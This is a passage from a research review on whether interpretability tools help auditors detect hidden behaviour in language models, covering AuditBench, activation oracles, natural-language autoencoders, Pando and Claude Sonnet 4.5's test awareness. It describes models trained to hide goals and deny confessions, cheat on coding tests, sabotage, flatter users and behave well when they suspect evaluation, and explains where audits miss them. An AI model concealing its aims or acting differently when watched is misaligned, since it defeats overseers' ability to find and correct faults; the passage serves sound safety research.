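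Concept ablation would be most valuable where suitable extra data is hard to obtain. Where such data is available, it needs to beat the simpler defences. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares some of these defences on GPT-4.1, but does not include concept ablation. It finds that mixing in the model's reports about itself worked better than either inoculation prompting or mixing in ordinary examples.

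### Noticing a fault before the answers change

Features may be more useful for warning developers that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. The models gave misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive.

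A test of the model's answers would have missed both problems. A simple probe might have caught them, since Vetter and colleagues cite several studies that found similar directions without SAEs. Wang and colleagues also knew which feature to watch. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list might well have become suspicious, but the team had not yet tried the method on a fault it didn't already know about.

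## Do white-box tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

OpenAI's researchers knew to watch the toxic persona feature, but an auditor has no such starting point. An alignment audit is a broad search for hidden goals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other unwanted tendencies in a model. The model may behave well whenever it suspects a test, and may deny having a hidden goal when asked, so if white-box tools have any advantage over questioning, it should show up in these audits.

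### Audits with a known answer

An auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. In an auditing game, one team trains such a model and another tries to work out what is wrong with it. Expert auditors are scarce, and each can play a given game only once because afterwards they know the answer.

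In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers described an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the model's hidden goal in 13% of single runs. Because the agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, the researchers also ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to its success. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same auditing game they used to test it, and results from one model cannot show which tools help in general.

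### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model is sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation, and another gives nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic.

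The team implanted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the rest on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. During the audit, they used a system prompt to tell each model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on 9%. The team therefore collected confessions and rewrote them to remove the admission. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and the other half with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. KTO cut the confession rates to about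 1–2%. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confession gives 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A language model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The team tested 13 configurations: chat alone, and chat plus one of 12 tools. They ran each configuration 16 times per model, so its overall score is based on 896 runs.

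Four of the tools were black-box. The agent could choose the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message (user sampling), have it continue plain text outside the chat format (text completion), or read reports from Petri, an automated tester. The first three also came in scaffolded versions, in which a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent saw all the results.

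The other five tools were white-box:

- The SAE tool listed the features most active on 50 general questions about the model's goals and habits. A language model first removed features that only concerned grammar or formatting, and tokens whose features had no common theme.
- The logit lens applied the model's final step to activations from a middle layer, which shows what the model might have said had it stopped there.
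- One steering tool added an honesty vector, made from the difference between activations on an honest and a dishonest answer.
- The other steering tool used the difference between answers with openings that invite a confession and answers with bland openings.
- The activation oracle described each token's activation in words five times.

### What each tool added

| Tool added to chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
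|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

These figures come from the revised paper. The March post gave about 37% for chat alone and over 50% for the two best scaffolded tools. The team later found that an error in the KTO data had caused some models to continue past their own answer and write the user's reply, so it retrained them and repeated every experiment.

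White-box tools clearly helped in only one of the four groups of models, those trained on documents and given SFT against confession. In that group, the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. For models trained on conversations and given SFT, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. For KTO models, the tools lowered it by three to four points. Honesty steering accounts for much of the poor average. The published figures imply that the other four tools averaged about three points above chat alone over all 56 models, while scaffolding added 16 to 23 points.

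The best white-box tools were activation oracles and steering towards confession. In the group where white-box tools helped, each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The most striking case was the model that opposes AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and with the SAE tool in 8 of 16. The SAE listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed the bias. Activation oracles did better still, with 14 of 16. (The March post reported this as 88% against 0%.)

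Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so this is a case of the elicitation confounder, in which better prompting would have been enough. The team had also used this model and 11 others to tune its tools, including the filter on SAE features, so a model outside that set would have been a better test.

The black-box tools also had an advantage in the choice of prompts, because the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools were limited to a fixed set of 50. Scaffolded text completion led because it did well on models trained on documents, succeeding 87% of the time after SFT and 83% after KTO. Its overall score implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The difference is unsurprising, because a model trained on plain text about its own behaviour is likely to reproduce some of it when it continues plain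 text.

For models trained with KTO on conversations, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. AuditBench gives little reason to expect that either kind of tool would find the problem in a dangerous future model that resembled these.

### Why good evidence did not help the agent

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues scored the tools separately by asking a language model whether their outputs pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The team calls this difference the tool-to-agent gap and suggests three causes.

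Agents underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often chose openings the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. Scaffolding helped by taking these choices away from the agent.

Noisy tools also distracted agents from methods that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents pursued these false leads. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model about a third as many questions as those with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. The agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 37 with Petri's reports.

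Even when agents had relevant evidence, they often could not turn it into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The feature's connection to the cheating is much easier to see if you already know about the cheating. Agents had the same problem with black-box evidence. Petri's reports described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

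The team says the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Better agents could plausibly use the tools that current agents neglect and consider the hypotheses they miss. But even a better agent cannot extract a signal that isn't there, which may be why similar tools did not help agents predict the effects of prompt edits.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer can narrow the auditor's search by asking only what has changed since an earlier version of the model, an approach called model diffing. One method compares the two models' features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains a single dictionary of features on two models at once and presents the features found in only one of them as leads for further tests. However, an unusual feature does not necessarily come from fine-tuning. As one remedy, Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning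 an SAE in stages, switching the data and the model at different points.

Simpler comparisons have been hard to outperform. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods for finding differences between models, one using an SAE and the other using a language model to compare their answers. Both methods detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice, and both found undocumented differences between two releases of Gemini. Neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its users were women, mainly because this assumption rarely affected its answers to the 1,000 test prompts. Comparing internals therefore still required prompts that bring out the behaviour.

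Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the models' final scores for each possible next token. For a token *v* after some text *x*:

Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit of *v* in the fine-tuned model − logit of *v* in the original model

At each position in ordinary web text, they listed the tokens whose logits had risen most after fine-tuning, then counted how often each token appeared on the list. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit even in text about something else. The rise is usually too small to change what the model writes, but counting over many positions makes it detectable.

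*Diff Mining* mainly compares its method with Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations and uses it to find related tokens and steer the model. *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning data, up to two to one. This advantage carried over to a GPT-5 agent, which identified the subject of the fine-tuning better with these tokens than with ADL's output. On models with implanted biases, one pass of *Diff Mining* produced tokens related to about a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

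The method uses no activations, so it counts as black-box, but it needs every token's score from both models. Developers have these scores for their own models, but outside auditors often do not. No form of diffing will reveal a fault that both models share.

### Putting activations into words

An auditor could skip features and ask a model what an activation means. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) fine-tuned copies of several models to accept activations as part of a prompt. The copies learned to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts from their activations, and predict the words before or after the activations they received. Their training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, so fine-tuned models with secrets were a hard test.

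One set of 20 models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to use. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On another secret, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks. A simple black-box trick, having the model complete a user message that begins "The secret is", competed seriously with the oracles.

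An oracle's answer depends on the question, so the auditor must already have something to ask. Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the target model. One copy turns an activation *h* into a short description, and the other tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close match, which the team measures as the fraction of variance explained:

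FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the recreated activation) / (average squared distance of *h* from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6–0.8. The two copies could have developed a private code, so they were first trained on ordinary summaries of text. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the meaning of the words.

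Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on the same game as the 2025 agents. The model in that game secretly exploits errors in the reward model, the system that scores its answers in training. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data identified this as the cause of its behaviour in 12–15% of runs, while agents without one did so in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. These rates can't be compared with those from 2025, because the 2026 study used a different agent and gave more credit for evidence from inside the model.

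SAEs did not reliably help. In the 2025 work, they had helped only when researchers trained them on the data used to implant the goal, so they may have served mainly as a way to search that data. Search also worked well by itself when the agents had only the pretraining data, which contained documents about the reward model's errors. NLAs gave no benefit in that setting. They are more valuable when no document explains the fault, or when nobody can find the document that does.

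NLAs helped agents connect odd habits to one cause but did not help them find more habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a Llama-based copy of this model. They implanted known behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained one small set of extra weights to make all of them describe their own behaviour. With these weights added, the copy reported 16 of its 52 possible biases, up from two, but never reported its goal of getting high scores from the reward model.

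On AuditBench, the same adapter raised the agent's success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These comparisons used the models from before the data correction. The adapter needs access to the weights, but by Marks's definition it is a baseline, like a linear probe, rather than an interpretability method. *WaXup* (2026) also finds that this kind of adapter quickly memorises the models it trains on.

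### When the description is invented

A tool that writes fluent text can also produce false details. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, the NLA's description included a line about wearing a white jacket, which was nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can catch such an error by rereading the prompt, but rereading it won't verify a claim about the model's unstated reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were more often right than the names, details or quotations it gave. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The team therefore reads NLA output for repeated themes and confirms them with other methods. These patterns come from claims about the input text,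 which could be checked, and may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because a description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related project in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes still classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that users rely mainly on the reconstruction score to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

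More training does not reliably help either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common but did not become more common during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that they did increase in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposed identifying the range of activations that would fit a description instead of recreating a single one, which slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on auditing tasks such as noticing that a model had silently fabricated something. Scores on every task rose early in training, but some fell with longer training. Their extensions let NLAs use information from several layers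 and positions, and also reduced the number of false claims.

Activation oracles have further problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their scores by ten points, and that an oracle's fabrications were harder to spot because they were tailored to the question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case an auditor who has the transcript learns nothing new. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in one set of safety tests were too general to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where the activation contains a concept but the oracle fails to report it, so an auditor should not take the lack of a reported problem as a sign that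 a model is safe.

### Do implanted behaviours resemble natural ones?

In all these tests, researchers planted the hidden behaviours, usually by training the model briefly on one subject. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that this makes narrowly fine-tuned models unrealistically easy to detect, and ADL did perform worse as more ordinary data was mixed into the fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that a fault that emerged gradually over a model's whole training might be harder to find than the ones they planted. The oracle tests reduced this problem by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the training data for two of the three types of secret.

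Shenoy and colleagues measured part of the difference by taking two behaviours from AuditBench and comparing models that acquired them after the adapter was trained with models that had them from the beginning. With the adapter, the models reported the behaviours added later 22–26% of the time and the original behaviours 8–10%. Without it, they never reported either. A natural fault would often be present in every version of the model that the auditor has, as the original behaviours were.

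Implanted behaviours can also be unrealistically hard to find, since few real models have been trained specifically not to confess. AuditBench's four groups differ widely, so it is risky to rely on any one of them, and nobody knows which is closest to a future model that hides its aims.

AuditBench also differs from a real audit because every one of its models has something to find and the agent gets ten guesses. A real auditor must be able to conclude that nothing is wrong, which is harder when a tool raises false alarms. In a test, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33% of its reports on two models that had this behaviour, but also in 16% of its reports on models that did not.

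*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the test was easier in that respect than any of AuditBench's.

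## Can internals predict decisions that a model does not explain truthfully?

Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to avoid the elicitation confounder that complicates AuditBench's results. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. An agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

### Hidden rules and three kinds of explanation

Each model decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten fields. For a car, five are numbers, such as price and horsepower, and five have two possible values, such as new or used. The rule for the decision is a randomly generated decision tree of depth one to four. A depth-one rule might be to buy any car that gets at most 32 miles per gallon. A depth-three rule checks three fields in turn, and the result of one check can change the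 threshold for the next.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples per model and kept only models that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. A third of the models learned to add a reason that named the fields they had used. Another third were trained on the decisions alone. The rest learned to give reasons from a second tree that shared no fields with the tree they used for decisions, so their explanations were confident but wrong.

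For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs, the model's decisions on them, and the output of at most one tool on those inputs. It then wrote a rule for predicting the model's decisions, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. To ask a model for its reasons, the researchers began its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens. The table shows how many of the 90 decisions the rules predicted correctly, on average.

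| Added to the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

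Asking the model worked best when its explanations were truthful, though the lead over relevance patching was within the error bars. When the explanations were false, asking did worse than using the ten decisions alone. Relevance patching helped in all three groups, and it helped most when the agent had little other information. With three decisions instead of ten, it added about ten points for models that gave false explanations or none.

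A simple program did nearly as well without using the models' internals. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and used their votes to predict the decision on each new input. It scored 77.1% for models with no explanations and 78.5% for those with false ones, 0.2 points below relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees. Even so, its scores suggest that the agents had not made full use of the ten decisions. Relevance patching may therefore have helped partly by making up for the agents' weak reasoning.

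### How relevance patching works

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed relevance patching as a fast approximation to activation patching. The older approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the change in an activation, from *a* to *a*′, by a gradient *g*:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · *g*

A gradient is accurate only for very small changes, so the estimate can be badly wrong in a deep network. Relevance patching replaces *g* with a coefficient *ρ*, which it calculates by working back from the output one layer at a time:

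estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · *ρ*

At each layer, relevance patching treats some quantities as fixed, such as the attention weights and the scaling factors. This helps with GELU, for example, a common activation function that multiplies its input *x* by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. At *x* = −0.75, the output is −0.17 and the gradient is close to zero. Replacing *x* with 0 would raise the output by 0.17, but the gradient predicts almost no change. Relevance patching keeps the multiplier at its current value of 0.227 and predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. This estimate is exact only when the replacement value is zero, but it is often better than the gradient's for other values too.

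Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching and attribution patching, two approximations of activation patching, with activation patching itself on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the activation patching results was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. Both approximations need only two forward passes and one backward pass.

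*Pando* uses the same backward calculation but no second prompt. It starts from the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no", works back to the input words, and adds up the scores for the words in each field. Used this way, relevance patching is a form of feature attribution, so it shows which parts of the input mattered but not what the model did with them.

### Why the other tools did not help

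To find out whether the tools or the agent were at fault, Zhong and colleagues turned several tools' outputs directly into a score for each field. For the logit lens, they used the logit of the field's name. For SAEs, they used the features whose descriptions mentioned the field. They then took the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models and measured how much of the variation in the scores they could explain by knowing:

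1. which field the score was for,
2. the field's value in that input, and
3. whether the model's rule used the field.

They added these facts in order. The share of variation explained at each stage is *R*² = 1 − (unexplained variation) / (total variation). The table shows how much each fact added to *R*².

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
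| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Only the last column helps an agent find the rule. The logit lens gave the price an average score of −1.7 when the rule didn't use it and −0.9 when it did. For the brand, the averages were −9.9 and −9.5. An agent that ranked fields by these scores would usually put price above brand, whichever one the model used. With relevance patching, the brand's average score was 3.0 when the rule didn't use it and 10.2 when it did. The descriptions of the gradient-ranked SAE features, which the main comparison used, hardly ever mentioned any of the fields.

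Across all ten fields, relevance patching distinguished the fields in the rule from those outside it with an average AUC of 0.90. The logit lens and all the SAE versions scored about 0.50, the level expected by chance. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the tools reveal what a model represents, not how it decides. For example, a model may represent a car's price because the price is in the text, whether or not it uses the price to decide.

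This analysis explains the failures better than the agents' results alone could, but it leaves out circuit tracing and applies only to tools made for the original Gemma. In a personal account of the project, a member of Zhong and colleagues' team says cost was the main reason they did not adapt the tools to the fine-tuned models. The team also worried that training SAEs on relevant data would provide extra examples of the models' decisions.

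Word readouts of a model's internals can contain information about its decisions. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built rules from such readouts in fine-tuned classifiers. Across six tasks, a rule with one variable reproduced 76.7% of a classifier's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, not how much the readouts would improve predictions by someone who had already seen some of its decisions.

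### Finding the fields without finding the rule

Relevance patching was much better at finding the right fields than its accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the fields named by the agent that the rule really used) and recall (the share of the rule's fields that the agent named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

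For models with no explanations, relevance patching raised F1 by 16.8 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, but accuracy by only 4.7 points. At depth four, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7% and accuracy from 57.2% to 60.8%.

A depth-four rule uses only four fields, but its tree has 15 tests and 16 possible endpoints. Ten decisions can reach at most ten of them, so the agent has to guess the outcomes at the other six or more. It can know that colour and horsepower matter without knowing which combinations lead to "yes".

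Agents also ignored good evidence. One car-buying model's rule used drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and these three fields had the highest relevance scores. The agent's rule was to buy white cars with front-wheel drive, leaving out horsepower, perhaps because the simpler rule fitted most of the examples and it was prompted to start simple. The fields in its rule had 100% precision and 67% recall (an F1 of 80%), but the rule predicted only 75% of the new decisions.

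That agent came from an automated search in which Claude Code spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method. The search raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% with relevance patching to 82.7%. Gains elsewhere were smaller, and the search found no new source of information about the decisions.

### How much depends on the set-up

Fixing the inputs ruled out the obvious black-box method of changing one field at a time and checking whether the decision changes. Zhong and colleagues used this method themselves, thousands of times per field, to establish which fields each model used, but they did not let Claude Code alter inputs when it proposed doing so during its search. Relevance patching is therefore most useful when an auditor has a record of past decisions and can run the model on those inputs, but has little freedom to try new ones.

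The models were also small, their rules were artificial, and each field matched particular words in the input, which suits a method that scores words. For these reasons, the personal account describes *Pando*'s negative results as more trustworthy than its positive ones. A method that fails on such a simple problem seems unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

However, the negative results may partly reflect how the researchers trained the models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 of the car models that gave no explanations and found that the quality of the models' general conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original Gemma's. They then trained new models on the same rules with a method that caused less damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to help. Together, four measures of damage explained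 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's results changed, beyond what the depth of the rule explained.

Wang and colleagues also found that depth is a poor guide to difficulty. A single field could reproduce half of the depth-two rules they examined. Even at depth four, the best one-field rule matched 70.5% of decisions on average, about ten points more than the agents with relevance patching achieved at that depth. Finding that rule would require knowing all the answers in advance, but the gap shows that the agents fell short of what even a one-field rule can achieve. The agents' scores also varied a lot between runs. In five attempts on the same depth-three model, an agent with relevance patching scored between 47% and 87%.

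### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

*Pando*'s agents must predict decisions on inputs for which they have no activations. The task in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) suits white-box methods better. It is to predict whether a model answered an unfamiliar question correctly, using activations from the run that produced the answer.

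Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The five tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), judging whether a price falls between two limits, naming a city's country, answering MMLU questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. Earlier research had worked out all or part of the algorithm that models use for each task. The team made the questions unfamiliar by changing irrelevant details, such as the currency symbol, and these changes reduced the model's accuracy.

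Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still using the known algorithm. For IOI it works like this:

1. Using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, the researchers find the directions in its activations that record whether the answer is the first or second name. They do this with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that did best on MIB.
2. They run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and copy the activations along those directions into runs on several familiar prompts.
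3. If the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt was the second name, each patched run should now give the second name in its own prompt.
4. The share of patched runs that do so is the score. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way and is more likely to be wrong.

The table compares the AUC of this method with those of the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) and a linear probe trained on correct and incorrect answers to familiar prompts. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions.

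| Task and change | Confidence | Linear probe, last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country, both examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra option with a false hint | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

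Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings. On familiar prompts, confidence or an ordinary probe beat it in three of the five tasks. Simulation's advantage grew as the model became less accurate. In the country task, when the example cities were in Vietnam, the model got 89% of answers right, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. When the cities were in Suriname, the model got 72% right, and the score for confidence fell to 0.739 while the score for simulation stayed at 0.931.

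Huang and colleagues' task favours internals partly because they already knew what to look for. They only had to check whether a known mechanism was working, whereas *Pando*'s agents had to discover an unknown rule from ten examples. Huang and colleagues also used a fixed formula to turn the evidence into a prediction, so no agent could misread it.

But someone who knows the whole algorithm often doesn't need the model's internals. A few lines of code can find the right name in an IOI sentence or check whether a price is within a range, and a list of cities is enough for the country task. For these tasks, the results are better evidence that the mechanism is real than that the method is useful. MMLU is a more practical test, because knowing how a model selects an option doesn't reveal which option is right, but the gain over confidence there was only 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest that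 people who build benchmarks could use such predictions to decide which examples to check first.

### Predicting behaviour from familiar inputs alone

It is harder to predict how a model will treat new kinds of input before running it on any of them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting such failures a significant challenge for current interpretability. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) managed to predict behavior on new kinds of input in an artificial setting. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could classify every training example correctly by checking either that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules disagree on the string ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but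 is not properly nested.

The researchers looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. Models that had such heads on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But some of these heads did not help the models follow the rule. When the researchers forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier position, models with one type of head followed the rule less often, but models with another type followed it more often. This change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average.

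Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were the most reliable predictors, while Li and colleagues showed that a feature can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. The two groups were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues predict one model's individual answers, so it matters whether that model is using the right mechanism. Li and colleagues predict which rule a model has learned by comparing it with many similar models, so a reliable correlation is enough. To use Li and colleagues' approach on a deployed language model, a developer would need many comparable models whose behaviour on the unfamiliar inputs was already known.

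## Have internal findings affected decisions to release a model?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to use the model's behavior in tests to predict how it will treat real users. Anthropic has used interpretability to help with this since September 2025 and reports the results in its system cards. An internal finding affects a release only if it changes the developer's estimate of the risk and the new estimate leads the developer to retrain, delay or restrict the model. The cards contain many internal findings, but when developers explain a change to a risk estimate or a safeguard, they usually cite how the model behaved or what it could do.

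### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first white-box assessment of a model before release. Anthropic carried it out because Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier Claude models on most behavioural tests, but also remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test. In about 13% of conversations in automated audits, where another model plays out scenarios with the target, Sonnet 4.5 objected that it seemed to be in a test.

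Two outside testers saw the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of the model mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rate of deception in its tests. But when the institute directly asked the model to tell tests from real use, the model did no better than its predecessors. Anthropic infers that training had made the model's recognition of tests more prominent rather than giving it a new ability.

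Models that say they are being tested rarely go on to do anything harmful. Discarding those conversations and judging the model on the rest would fail if the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of unspoken awareness.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a middle layer and used it to compare the final model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On "honeypots", artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the feature that had grown most in activity was one that responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text and for fiction were also among the ten that grew most on some tests. On ordinary documents, features changed little. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so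 the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks.

Another comparison used only the models' output scores. For each possible next token, it exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model:

amplified logit = new logit + *α* × (new logit − old logit)

If a token's logit had risen from 2 to 3, setting *α* to 1 would raise it to 4. The amplified model said more often and sooner that it was being tested, including in a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had treated as real. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was close to mentioning the test in such cases. The researchers got this evidence without examining activations.

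### Suppressing the awareness

To find out whether unspoken awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest effect that left the model coherent, and excluded garbled answers.

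| Test | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, highest with steering | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The rise from 0% to roughly 8% that Google DeepMind describes matches the first row. The 8% figure is for the most effective steering vector. Most of the other vectors led to misaligned actions on 1–5% of the honeypots or on none.

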